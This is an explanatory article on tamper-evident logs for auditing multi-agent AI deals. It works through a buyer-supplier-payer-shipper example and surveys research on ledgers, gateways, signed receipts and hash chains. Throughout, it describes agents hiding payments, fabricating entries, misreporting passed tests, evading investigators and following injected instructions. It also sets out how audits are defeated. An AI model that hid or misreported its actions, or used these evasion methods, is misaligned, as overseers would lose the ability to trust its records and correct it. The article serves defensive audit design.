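# Tamper-evident action logs for multi-agent AI systems with possibly deceptive participants

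## What a shared log must show and who may lie

An action log lists what a system did, in order. In a tamper-evident log, a person who checks the log can tell if someone has changed, removed or moved an entry. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, has worked this way since the 2010s.

AI agents have given the technique a new use. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools, such as by sending an email or making a payment. Agents from different companies now deal with one another directly, and when a deal goes wrong, each company has only its own account of it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which writes internet standards), gives the example of a traveller who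 asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and cannot find out which of the three agents went wrong. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

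A shared log puts the separate accounts in one place, but the parties who write and run it are the ones under investigation. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as "the record is produced by the suspects" and proposes a design for investigating harm done by groups of agents.

### One deal in eight entries

In this example, four companies each run one agent: a buyer A, a supplier B, a payer C and a shipper D. Together, the agents write eight log entries.

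1. A asks B for a price.
2. B quotes 900.
3. A accepts.
4. B raises the price to 1,100.
5. A tells C to pay 900.
6. C pays.
7. B tells D to ship.
8. D ships.

If the entries are true, complete and in the right order, they can be used to settle most disputes about the deal. A accepted 900 before B raised the price, so A has a good case that it owes only 900.

Now suppose that C makes a second payment and does not log it. This is an *omission*, an action that took place but is missing from the log. All eight entries are still true, and reading them closely will not uncover the second payment because, as Zhao observes, no field in a record reveals an event that nobody wrote down.

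B has a different motive. It claims that the increase came before the acceptance, which would mean that A agreed to 1,100 and still owes 200. B's entry is genuine but in the wrong place, so this is a *reordering*. B could attempt it by writing an earlier time into entry 4, or the party running the log could put entry 4 ahead of entry 3. Entries can also be out of order without anyone lying. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) warn that authors sign their statements before submitting them, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an IETF standard for public logs of signed statements. Unless the log's policy promises it, a reader cannot assume that entries appear in the order they were issued.

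In the third case, the log operator, which runs the log's server, shows A a quote of 900 and an outside auditor a quote of 1,100. Each reader sees one consistent history and has no reason for suspicion. *Equivocation* means giving different parties conflicting statements, each presented as the only one, and the two versions of the log are a *fork*. If B signs its quotes, the operator cannot do this alone, because B must have signed both. Agents can also equivocate without the operator's help. For example, B could send A one price and D another.

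Finally, D logs a shipment that never left the warehouse. This *fabrication*, an entry for an event that did not happen, can be well formed, signed by D and correctly placed. As Birkholz and colleagues put it, registration in a log proves only who made a statement, which may still be false.

Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. The auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao borrows, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record). Fabrication violates occurrence and omission violates completeness, and evidence for one property is not evidence for the other. Some authors add a further fault, rewriting, such as changing a failing test to a passing one or replacing one filename with another. A rewrite amounts to omitting the true entry and fabricating a false one.

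### The parties and what each can touch

Six kinds of party handle the record between an action and the verdict on it, and any of them may lie. One that is easy to overlook is the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the record of the run.

| Party | What it can touch | Lies open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own messages and tool calls, and any entry it writes itself | Leaving out or inventing its own actions; telling two parties different things |
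| Harness | Everything that passes between model and tools, and usually the record of the run | Dropping, altering or inventing entries, including words the model never produced |
| Company running the agent | The harness, the stored records and usually the signing key | All of the above, under a valid signature |
| Log operator | Which entries enter the log, their positions, and the answer each reader gets | Refusing or dropping entries, reordering them, showing different histories |
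| Witness | Its own countersignature | Signing two conflicting histories, or refusing to sign an honest one |
| Auditor | Its own copy of the entries and its own findings | Clearing a guilty agent, accusing an innocent one, or never looking |

A checkpoint is the operator's signed statement of how long the log is and what it contained at one moment. A witness countersigns a checkpoint after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. The auditor, not the witness, judges whether the entries are true by reading them and comparing them with rules or other records.

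The distinction between agent and harness matters because an entry attributed to B may have been written entirely by the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness is the only writer in all of them. A dishonest company could therefore falsify the record through the harness without changing its model.

Parties can also collude. Sardianos and colleagues consider a recorder that conspires with the agents it records, and conclude that nobody can defeat it inside one organisation. The most a design can do is make the recorder's account conflict with other organisations' records. This is an argument for spreading the roles among A, B, C, D and outsiders, but Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their own architecture fails if the operators of all the roles collude, or if a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary.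 A participant that may depart from the rules in any way, including by lying and conspiring, is usually called *Byzantine*. How many Byzantine participants a log can tolerate depends on the guarantee.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

Tamper-evident logs rely mainly on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice find two inputs that share a hash, or work backwards from a hash to an input that produces it. So if A keeps the hash of B's quote of 900, B cannot later produce a quote of 1,100 that matches.

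In mid-2021, one accidentally flipped bit made a Certificate Transparency log called Yeti 2022 unusable. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) reports that the correct hash of one entry began with "ty69", but the hash that went into the log began with "ti69". Ayer thought the most likely cause was a cosmic ray or a similar hardware fault. To repair the log, its operator would have needed to find an input that hashes to the faulty value. That would have meant breaking the hash function, which the log relies on to prevent forgery.

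Hashes reveal changes to content, and digital signatures also tie that content to an author. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature, message and key belong together. If B signs "900" and someone changes it to "1,100", the check fails. B cannot convincingly deny the quote later, and A cannot invent a quote in B's name. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, nobody can frame a party for a statement it did not issue, as long as that party keeps control of its keys.

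A signature identifies a key, and the name attached to the key is only as reliable as the control over who can use it. A language model does not guard a secret the way a person guards a password, and the software around it normally does the signing. B's signature therefore shows that whoever controls B's key approved the entry. This could be B's harness or an employee of B's company. If one hosting firm held the keys of all four agents, it could write and sign every entry in the deal by itself. For this reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz want each agent to sign with a key bound to its own identity, never with a long-lived shared key.

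Anyone who obtains a log operator's private key can sign a rival history that looks official. *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* (Böck, 2020) reported that in 2020 attackers exploited a flaw in Saltstack, a tool for managing servers, and compromised the private key of a Certificate Transparency log run by DigiCert. DigiCert retired the log. DigiCert (2020) argued that the wider system stayed reliable because certificate issuers must post to several logs. A private log shared by four companies would lack that protection unless they built it.

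Signatures that are secure today may later become forgeable. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Separately, the US standards agency NIST is moving its standards to signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, as *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes. Companies may need a log in court ten years from now. If forging B's old signatures had become possible by then, a quote bearing one would prove little unless other parties had kept a hash of the log from before that happened.

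*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades records on a scale from no protection, through append-only storage and hash-linked entries, to signed entries. Only two of the surveyed approaches offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

Even the top of that scale concerns only what happens to an entry after it is written. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a harness for coding agents, and making aider write a false record as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, promises the integrity of the events it records but lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

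### Tamper-evident is not tamper-proof

Vendors sometimes advertise a tamper-proof log, meaning one that nobody could alter, but Zhao lists this among the claims that no audit can establish. An auditor can check signatures and compare the log with a checkpoint that another party holds. Finding no alteration in that comparison does not show that alteration was impossible.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) precisely defines the weaker promise for a log whose operator is not trusted at all. The operator owns the disks, so it can always destroy or change what is on them. The design prevents it from doing so unnoticed by requiring it to prove, on demand, that a given entry is still present and that today's log agrees with yesterday's. If the operator deletes entry 4 and A or B asks for it, the operator has no valid proof to offer.

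Crosby and Wallach argue, however, that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, whatever its data structure, and that an operator who knows which entries will escape audit can safely tamper with those. They also assume at least one incorruptible auditor. Certificate Transparency logs likewise do not detect wrongly issued certificates themselves. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* leaves that to interested parties such as website owners. When a log fails an auditor's check, the auditor generally has signed proof of the log's misbehaviour that it can show to others.

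None of this stops C's second payment, because the money leaves the account before any auditor opens the log. Prevention requires a check before the action, such as a bank refusing any transfer without a matching approval. A log can deter a party that expects to be penalized if caught, and it can support a claim for repayment. It helps much less when the action can't be reversed, such as publishing a confidential file.

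### Mistake, break-in or intent

C's missing entry could have at least three explanations. Perhaps the bank's reply timed out, C's harness retried the payment, and a bug kept the retry out of the log. Perhaps an outsider planted an instruction in an invoice that C read (an attack called prompt injection), and C followed it. Or C may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its operators did not intend, and it paid twice and hid the fact because that served those aims.

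The first checks give the same result in all three cases, whatever the motive, because they compare only signatures, hashes and lists of entries. In each case, the bank's list has a payment that the log lacks. The auditor can therefore establish that the payment happened without any theory of what goes on inside the model, but a failed check is poor evidence of malice.

In certificate logs, apparent equivocation has sometimes been accidental. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures since 2016 and traces one to a security compromise. In four, a log signed inconsistent summaries of its own contents, which looks exactly like equivocation to an outsider. In 2016 this happened because an operator had reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2020 because an operator had connected a test log to the live system's storage. Agents also make false statements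 innocently. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes coding agents reporting that tests had passed when none had run, and acknowledges that the agents may have believed this. But the certificate figures probably understate the share of deliberate faults to expect among agents. They describe operators running infrastructure, not parties bargaining over money, and deliberate faults should be more common where a false entry is profitable.

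The auditor can distinguish the three explanations later by looking at what surrounds the fault. A bug occurs regardless of who is watching, but a misaligned agent may plan around the investigation. Sardianos and colleagues describe an agent that gives innocent-sounding reasons for its actions and spreads a harmful act over several interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. A log built only to catch accidents would miss such an agent, so the design has to assume the worst case even though most alarms will turn out to be configuration faults. With C, the auditor would first confirm the second payment from the bank's record before asking why it is missing from the log.

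## Deciding who records each action, so that omissions show

C never wrote an entry for its second payment, so every hash, signature and checkpoint on its log still verifies. The auditor can find the payment only if someone outside C's company recorded it. Zhao proves this and shows how much the outside record must cover.

### Two histories behind one log

Suppose C's company claims that C made no payment without an instruction from A. An auditor reads the available records and returns a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls the auditor's rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

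The proof assumes that the audited party (here C and the company that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as the bank, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. A "world" is one complete history of the period, including all the records, that fits these assumptions, and the proof needs only two.

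| | What C did | C's log | Bank's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Paid 900 once, as instructed | One payment | One payment |
| World 2 | Paid 900, then paid again without an instruction | One payment | Two payments |

An auditor who reads only C's log finds the same entries in both worlds, so must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, the only sound verdict is "undecidable" (Zhao's Lemma 1).

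Corollary 1 extends the result to any set of records. If, whatever happened, one more forbidden payment could have taken place without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, then no sound rule ever returns "supported". That answer is wrong if the claim is already false. If the claim is true, there is another possible world in which the forbidden payment took place and C omitted it. The auditor sees the same records in both worlds, so Lemma 1 applies.

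By Corollary 3, sealing C's entries cannot justify "supported" under the same condition, whether the seal is a signature, a hash chain (in which each entry includes the hash of the one before) or a checkpoint held by an outsider. The entries and the checkpoint are the same whether or not the omitted payment happened, so everything verifies in both worlds.

Assuming that C never invents entries is generous to C, but it does not weaken these results. The auditor would have even more possible worlds to tell apart if C could also invent entries.

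An auditor needs much less evidence to refute the claim that C made only the payments A instructed than to support it. If the bank's list accurately shows two payments and the complete list of A's instructions contains only one, the claim is false, even if half of C's log is missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any forbidden payment. Even those may not be enough, because C might have a way to pay that avoids them.

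The refutation works only if the list of instructions is complete. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, an agent sends an email that needed prior approval, but a storage migration has destroyed the approval server's log for that hour. No surviving record shows the approval, but someone may have given it, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable". In another example, an agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. C's company could give that last explanation for a payment on the bank's list. The bank or gateway should therefore record which client made each payment or sent each email, as well as which account was used.

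A deal between companies also makes it less safe to assume that the other writers are accurate. A keeps the list of its own instructions and benefits if C looks guilty, so it could delete a second instruction and blame C for obeying it. C can defend itself if it kept the instruction signed by A.

### What single-writer records leave out

Users often learn what an agent did from the summary it writes at the end of a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares such summaries with the harness's logs, using 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions that allowed the comparison, the average summary left out 90.6% of the logged actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone scored about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

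These figures are not evidence of deception. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. A summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and nobody would want to read it. Summaries were also only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Claims with no matching action are more troubling. One agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code) in a session whose log contained no command to create one. The study tried to count such claims using a language model, which classified 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. But its labels agreed poorly with a human coder's and erred in the agents' favor, so the study draws no conclusion from the count.

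The study treats the harness's log as the truth, but Dai and colleagues found that such a log can be incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. It does the same with calls that contain an argument it rejects. In 28 unmodified runs with the model GPT-5.5, 37 of the 412 tool calls, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records, yet the records looked complete and orderly. The harness had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so the records mostly omitted attempts, not completed actions.

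Most harnesses do not try to prevent this. Thirteen of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keep no log designed to be checked by outsiders, and the other three keep an append-only log that the harness itself writes. Sealing such a log does not help, as the aider test showed.

Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers can notice that something is wrong with a record. They took 115 records and made one careful change to a copy of each, removing, altering or inventing a message. They gave readers one copy at a time without saying which kind it was. Three people read each copy, and the majority decided.

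| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but partly by suspecting many records, including two in five of the honest ones. Omissions were especially hard to detect. Sonnet 5 called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek suspected more honest records (11 of 14) than incomplete ones (8 of 14). The models were better at detecting an invented sentence about passing tests. Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 cases when asked whether the record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14.

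The same records were good for debugging, with the three models identifying the underlying software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. Newer models may be better at spotting clumsy edits. But Lemma 1 applies to every reader, however capable, if an omission leaves a record identical to an honest one.

### A gateway that every action must pass

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action. A second writer is a recorder that neither the agent nor its harness controls. The simplest kind is a gateway, a component that the action has to travel through. For payments, it would work like this:

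1. C's company removes the bank credentials from C's harness and gives them to a gateway that someone else runs.
2. C asks the gateway to pay. The gateway makes the payment and writes its own entry, with the client, the payee, the amount and the bank's reference number.
3. An auditor regularly compares the gateway's entries with C's log in both directions. A payment that only the gateway recorded is an omission by C. A payment that appears only in C's log is a fabrication, unless it travelled by another route.

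The entries need enough detail for this comparison. Nian and colleagues distinguish action coverage (whether an action appears in the record) from record fidelity (whether the record keeps enough fields to reconstruct the action). A log that records every database query but omits the arguments and the returned data has full coverage but poor fidelity. If C logged only "payment made", the auditor could not tell a payment of 900 from one of 1,100.

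Comparing two records of the same actions makes it easy to spot what one of them omits. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, took the records of 48 agent runs, deleted either the first tool call or all of them, and compared the result with a second record made as each tool finished. Exact comparison flagged every deletion and no unchanged record. A check that looked only for the names of required tools flagged just the 24 runs in which a tool was required. However, the same process produced both records. The comparison would miss an omission common to both, as well as an effect that neither recorded.

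A gateway run by C's own company has this weakness too, because the company could drop the same payment from both lists. The bank's statement is stronger evidence, since C's company cannot edit it. A gateway also covers only the route it controls. According to Zhao, an audit cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path, so the auditor has to ask what other accounts, cards or passwords C could use.

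### A ledger on both sides of the harness

The gateway records that C paid but not what led to the payment. If C's harness changed a message before the model read it, the gateway would record a normal payment request. Dai and colleagues address this with a ledger at the two boundaries a harness cannot avoid, where it calls the model and where it acts on its environment.

A proxy logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model. A separate process on the environment side logs each program that starts, its exit code (the number it returns to signal success or failure) and each file that changes. The database accepts new rows but no edits. In the strictest tests, the researchers also blocked all network access from the harness except through the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

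After a run, a script divides the harness's record into units, such as a message, a tool call's arguments or a tool output. It then compares the units with the ledger in both directions, as with the gateway. If the record ends with the agent saying that all tests pass, but the ledger contains no such reply from the model, the script flags the statement as a fabrication.

The most informative test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The researchers set every rule before the runs, then altered 66 copies of the records. The script reported 64 of the alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it found no false additions, and it correctly reported omissions in 15 where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

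An earlier test on five record formats gave a similar detection rate, 109 of 115. The script found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. False alarms were harder to judge because the script needs a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes but that never reaches the model. With the exemptions named in advance, the script flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. After the researchers read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one. The 84-run test is therefore better evidence of a low false-alarm rate. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different tasks, and the script flagged all 199.

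A ledger of model traffic is vulnerable because the harness can lie to the model as well as in the record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failing test result into a passing one before the model saw it. The model side of the ledger then contained the same false result, which misled a model that read the ledger. But the environment side had logged the test program's exit code. Comparing the two sides exposed the lie in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

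The researchers then gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed. All 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record passed, because the script checked only whether each unit had a match in the ledger. A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only one unit, with a narrow exception for repeated tool outputs. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

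The ledger has several other limits. The environment side logs a program's exit code but not its output, and the final output of a run never returns to the model. A change to the final output can therefore go undetected, as happened with one of the two alterations missed in the 84-run test. The script does not check the prompts that the harness writes. Whoever operates the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

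All of these tests involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes. C's most important action is a call to a bank, so its ledger would have to log that connection as well as programs and files.

### Receipts from the other side

Most consequential actions involve another party that can record them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it. If C's bank used Sello, a payment would produce a receipt in four steps.

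1. C presents an authorization token to the bank. The token contains an encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token's issuer has signed it, so C cannot substitute another key.
2. The bank acts on the request and writes a receipt with a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the outcome and the time.
3. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the bank's own key, and publishes it in a public log.
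4. The owner finds the receipts by a reference derived from the token, decrypts them and compares them with what the agent reported.

C and its harness never hold the bank's signing key, so they cannot forge or alter a receipt. Sello is meant to protect an agent's owner from the agent and from the firm that hosts it. But in the four-company deal, C's owner is also a suspect and could withhold the decrypted receipts. A would need its own copy of each receipt from the bank, or a rule requiring C's owner to disclose every receipt.

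Figuera lists three gaps. An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipt, a service can collude with the agent's operator, and services currently have little reason to issue receipts. The last gap may be the most serious in practice. Banks already keep payment records for their own purposes, but a warehouse or a small web service might see no reason to run extra software for someone else's audit.

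A receipt from the receiver alone also doesn't protect the sender, since a dishonest service could sign for a request that nobody made. If the sender signs the request and the receiver signs an acknowledgement that includes the request's hash, neither can invent the exchange alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, calls for each participant to sign the records of its own agents' actions, which commits the signer to that account. If C's company has signed a list with one payment, it can't later produce a different list without contradicting the signed one.

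The receiver might refuse to sign. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a design for communication between people's personal agents, requires two signatures only for judgments about an exchange, because requiring them for everything would make the agents wait for each other constantly. It also sets a time limit, so a party that withholds its signature cannot block the other, and its silence is recorded as evidence. The people the agents act for then settle the dispute using a side-by-side comparison of the two ledgers. Silence alone is weak evidence, because a network failure looks the same. If both parties to an action want to hide it, there will be no receipt.

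### Numbers without gaps

Sequence numbers make a missing entry visible with little overhead. Sardianos and colleagues place recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each channel has its own counter. If entry 17 follows entry 15, the auditor knows that entry 16 existed and can ask for it. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that this works only on channels that a recorder covers.

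The benefit depends on who assigns the numbers. If C numbers its own entries, it can log one payment as number 1, leave out the other, and give its next entry number 2, so there is no gap. If someone else, such as the log operator, later dropped one of C's entries, that would still leave a gap. If the gateway assigns the numbers, C's two payments might be 41 and 42. If C logs 41 but leaves out 42, the gap shows when C later logs payment 43.

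A missing entry at the end of a log leaves no gap. If payment 42 is left out and C makes no more payments, its log stops at 41. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026), which describes a logging system, reports a similar problem with exported evidence files. In tests, the verifier caught every removal from the middle of a file, but files with sections cut off the end still verified. The fix was to check a signature over the full list of sections. A gateway could likewise sign a count at the end of each day, such as "42 payments", even on days with none.

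### Writing the intention before acting

If a harness logs each action only after taking it, a crash between the two steps can leave a payment made but not recorded. If the harness must log each intended action first, the same crash leaves an entry with no result, and the auditor knows where to look. Such an entry does not prove that the payment happened, so the harness must log the result too.

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system built at Meta that divides an agent into four components around a shared log. For a payment, they would act in this order:

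1. The Driver asks the model what to do next and logs the intention to pay.
2. One or more Voters read the intention, check it against fixed rules or ask another model about it, and log their votes.
3. The Decider counts the votes and logs a decision to commit or abort.
4. The Executor, the only component that can touch the outside world, carries out the committed payment and logs the result.

Each component can write only certain types of entry. The Executor, for example, cannot log a vote. This matters because the Executor is the component most likely to misbehave, since it runs code that a model wrote.

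LogAct was designed mainly to recover from crashes and block unsafe actions. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to make an agent perform an extra task. With an older model from 2024, these attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time without any defence. LogAct with two Voters blocked every unwanted action, but reduced the model's success at ordinary tasks by 3% and added 82% to the running time, mostly because of the voting. The logs took up little space. A 30-second task produced about 80 kilobytes, including 70 kilobytes of the agent's standing instructions.

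The guarantee assumes that only the Executor acts for the agent and that it reports truthfully. Otherwise, the log can omit actions and fail to match the world. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider an Executor that runs harmful code, modifies itself and lies about every later action. The log would still contain only approved intentions, but it would no longer match the environment. They suggest comparing the log with the environment, which again requires a record from outside the Executor.

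Janus applies a similar order to payments and other tool calls, with a rule that Arslan calls "evidence before effect". Janus enforces the rule in only one of its two modes. In that mode, it sits between the agent and its tools, which communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Janus holds each gated action until the decision that permits it is safely on disk. In the other mode, the agent's own software asks Janus for permission and then acts, so it could ignore a refusal and pay anyway. Janus's log would contain the refusal, but only the payment's own record would show that the money had moved.

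Arslan killed the program at every step of its test scenarios, 144 times in one setup and 81 in another. The program resumed each time and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. Janus added a median of about 5 milliseconds to a single action on an empty log. With 256 requests at once, it added 66 milliseconds, well over its 25-millisecond budget.

Arslan also tested Janus on fifty invented loan applications, with a limit of 5,000 euros per loan. When the model's instructions omitted the limit, the model approved six larger loans. The agent paid all six without Janus and none with it, because Janus used a separate program to check each amount. Arslan notes that three lines of code would also have blocked these payments, and that Janus's contribution was a signed record of each decision. When the instructions included the limit, neither version paid a loan above it. These runs used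 the cooperative mode, so they do not test an agent that tries to evade the log.

An entry logged before the action can still be false. In one loan application for 40,000 euros, a planted instruction made the model declare 4,000, and Janus evaluated the loan on that amount. Arslan also found that an agent could ask a person to approve 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while waiting, and use the approval for the larger sum. Each entry was valid by itself, so the audit accepted the sequence. Janus now ties each approval to the exact proposal the person was asked about.

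### C's second payment by two routes

If C's second payment exactly repeats the first (900 to B from the same account), an auditor who checks only whether each bank payment has a matching log entry will match both payments to entry 6 and find nothing wrong. Repeated sentences got past Dai and colleagues' first script in the same way. The auditor has to match each log entry to only one payment, preferably by the bank's reference number.

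Under that rule, the result depends on how C paid. It might have used its normal bank connection and left out the entry, or used a card that the other companies did not know about.

| Remedy | Normal bank connection | Unknown card |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on C's own log | Misses it | Misses it |
| Gateway or bank list compared with the log | Catches it | Misses it |
| Ledger at both boundaries | Catches it if the ledger logs calls to the bank | Catches the attempt if the model requested it or the call crossed a logged connection |
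| Receipt signed by the bank | Catches it if the auditor gets every receipt | Catches it only if the card's issuer also gives receipts |
| Numbers assigned by C | Misses it | Misses it |
| Numbers assigned by the gateway | Catches it at the next payment or closing count | Misses it |
| Intention logged first, enforced by a gateway | Blocks a payment with no logged intention | Misses it |
| Intention logged first, by C's cooperation | Misses it if C ignores the rule | Misses it |

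An action can be duplicated even when logging first is enforced. Janus may deliver a held action twice if the receiving service crashes partway through, because Janus's MCP proxy does not pass on the unique key that would let the service recognise a repeat. One approved intention could then produce two payments, so C's company should compare its log with the bank's list even if every payment goes through a gateway.

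The unknown card is more a problem of access than of logging. Before the deal starts, the companies can require C to hold no payment credentials of its own and can restrict its network connection to the gateway. If C's company secretly gives it a card anyway, the payment may be discovered only through the card issuer or the recipient. If the recipient was B, the 900 it received gives it a reason not to report the payment.

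## Sealing the entries with hash chains and Merkle trees

Someone with access to the server could still change an entry after it is logged. Suppose B wishes it had raised its price to 1,500 and persuades the log operator to rewrite entry 4. B's signature doesn't prevent this, because B can sign the new version too. The other companies need a way to detect that entry 4 was changed.

### Linking each entry to the one before

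The simplest way is a hash chain, in which each hash covers an entry and the hash before it. In the formula that Crosby and Wallach give, with the symbol ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end, the fourth hash in the deal is:

`s4 = H(s3 ‖ entry 4)`

The last hash, s8, therefore depends on all eight entries and their order. If the operator changes only entry 4, a reader who recomputes the chain gets different values for s4 through s8. Deleting entry 4 or swapping it with entry 3 also changes the recomputed hashes.

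However, the formula contains no secret, so the operator can change entry 4, replace hashes s4 to s8 with recomputed ones, and still have a consistent chain. The operator can also delete entries 7 and 8, which leaves a valid chain of six. To detect either change, a reader needs a hash from the original chain that the operator can't alter. If A saved s8, the rewritten chain will not match it. A copy of s3 would not help, because s3 does not depend on entry 4.

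Readers keep checkpoints of the log. For a hash chain, a checkpoint contains the log's length and latest hash. If the operator later presents a chain that conflicts with a reader's checkpoint, the reader can show the checkpoint to others.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The test was also easy, because the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes. An operator who did would have escaped detection at all ten positions.

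Proving that one entry belongs to a long hash chain takes a lot of data, because the operator has to account for every entry between it and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million entries, this means sending 40 million hashes on average. A chain is good enough for a log of eight entries, or for any log that every auditor already reads in full.

### Protecting old entries from a later break-in

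Some older designs address a different threat, in which the machine that keeps the log is honest until an intruder takes it over. Forward security means that the intruder cannot forge or alter entries from before the break-in, even with the machine's current key. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for logs. They also describe a widely copied design by Schneier and Kelsey, which dates from 1999. If C's harness used it, it would work like this:

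1. The harness and a trusted server agree on a secret key before the log starts.
2. For each entry, the harness extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a short code over the new hash. Only someone with that key can produce the code.
3. The harness puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key, and erases the old one.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the chain and sends the last hash and its code to the server. The server derives the last key from the original one and checks the code.

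An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only the sixth key and can't derive the earlier ones from it. But Ma and Tsudik found two ways around the design. One is a truncation attack, in which the intruder deletes entries 4 and 5 and leaves a valid log that ends at entry 3. The server has no record of how many entries there should be, so it accepts the shorter log.

The other attack works because the auditor's query covers only the last code. The intruder rewrites entries that the server has not yet received, recomputes the chain, leaves the old codes in place and adds a new entry with a valid code. The auditor's check passes, and the server detects the forgery only when it receives the full log and checks every code.

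Ma and Tsudik address this by folding each new signature into a single running signature and erasing the individual ones. Nobody can then remove the last two entries' contribution without knowing the signatures that went into it, so the intruder must keep the running signature intact or start again from nothing. However, an auditor checking one entry has to verify all of them. An intruder who finds an old copy of the running signature, for example in a backup, could also cut the log back to match it.

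None of this protects A from C's company, which could keep a copy of the original key and rewrite the log from entry 1 at any time. Crosby and Wallach assume an untrusted operator, which fits the four-company deal better. Forward security is still useful as a second layer because it limits what an outsider can do after, say, a successful prompt injection.

### A tree over the eight entries

A Merkle tree gives the same protection as a chain with far shorter proofs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, build it from two kinds of hash. A leaf hash covers one entry, and a node hash covers the two hashes below it:

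`leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)`

`node = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)`

For the eight entries, the operator computes eight leaf hashes, h1 to h8, and combines them in pairs until one hash remains. That hash is the root, R8.

```
                     R8
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
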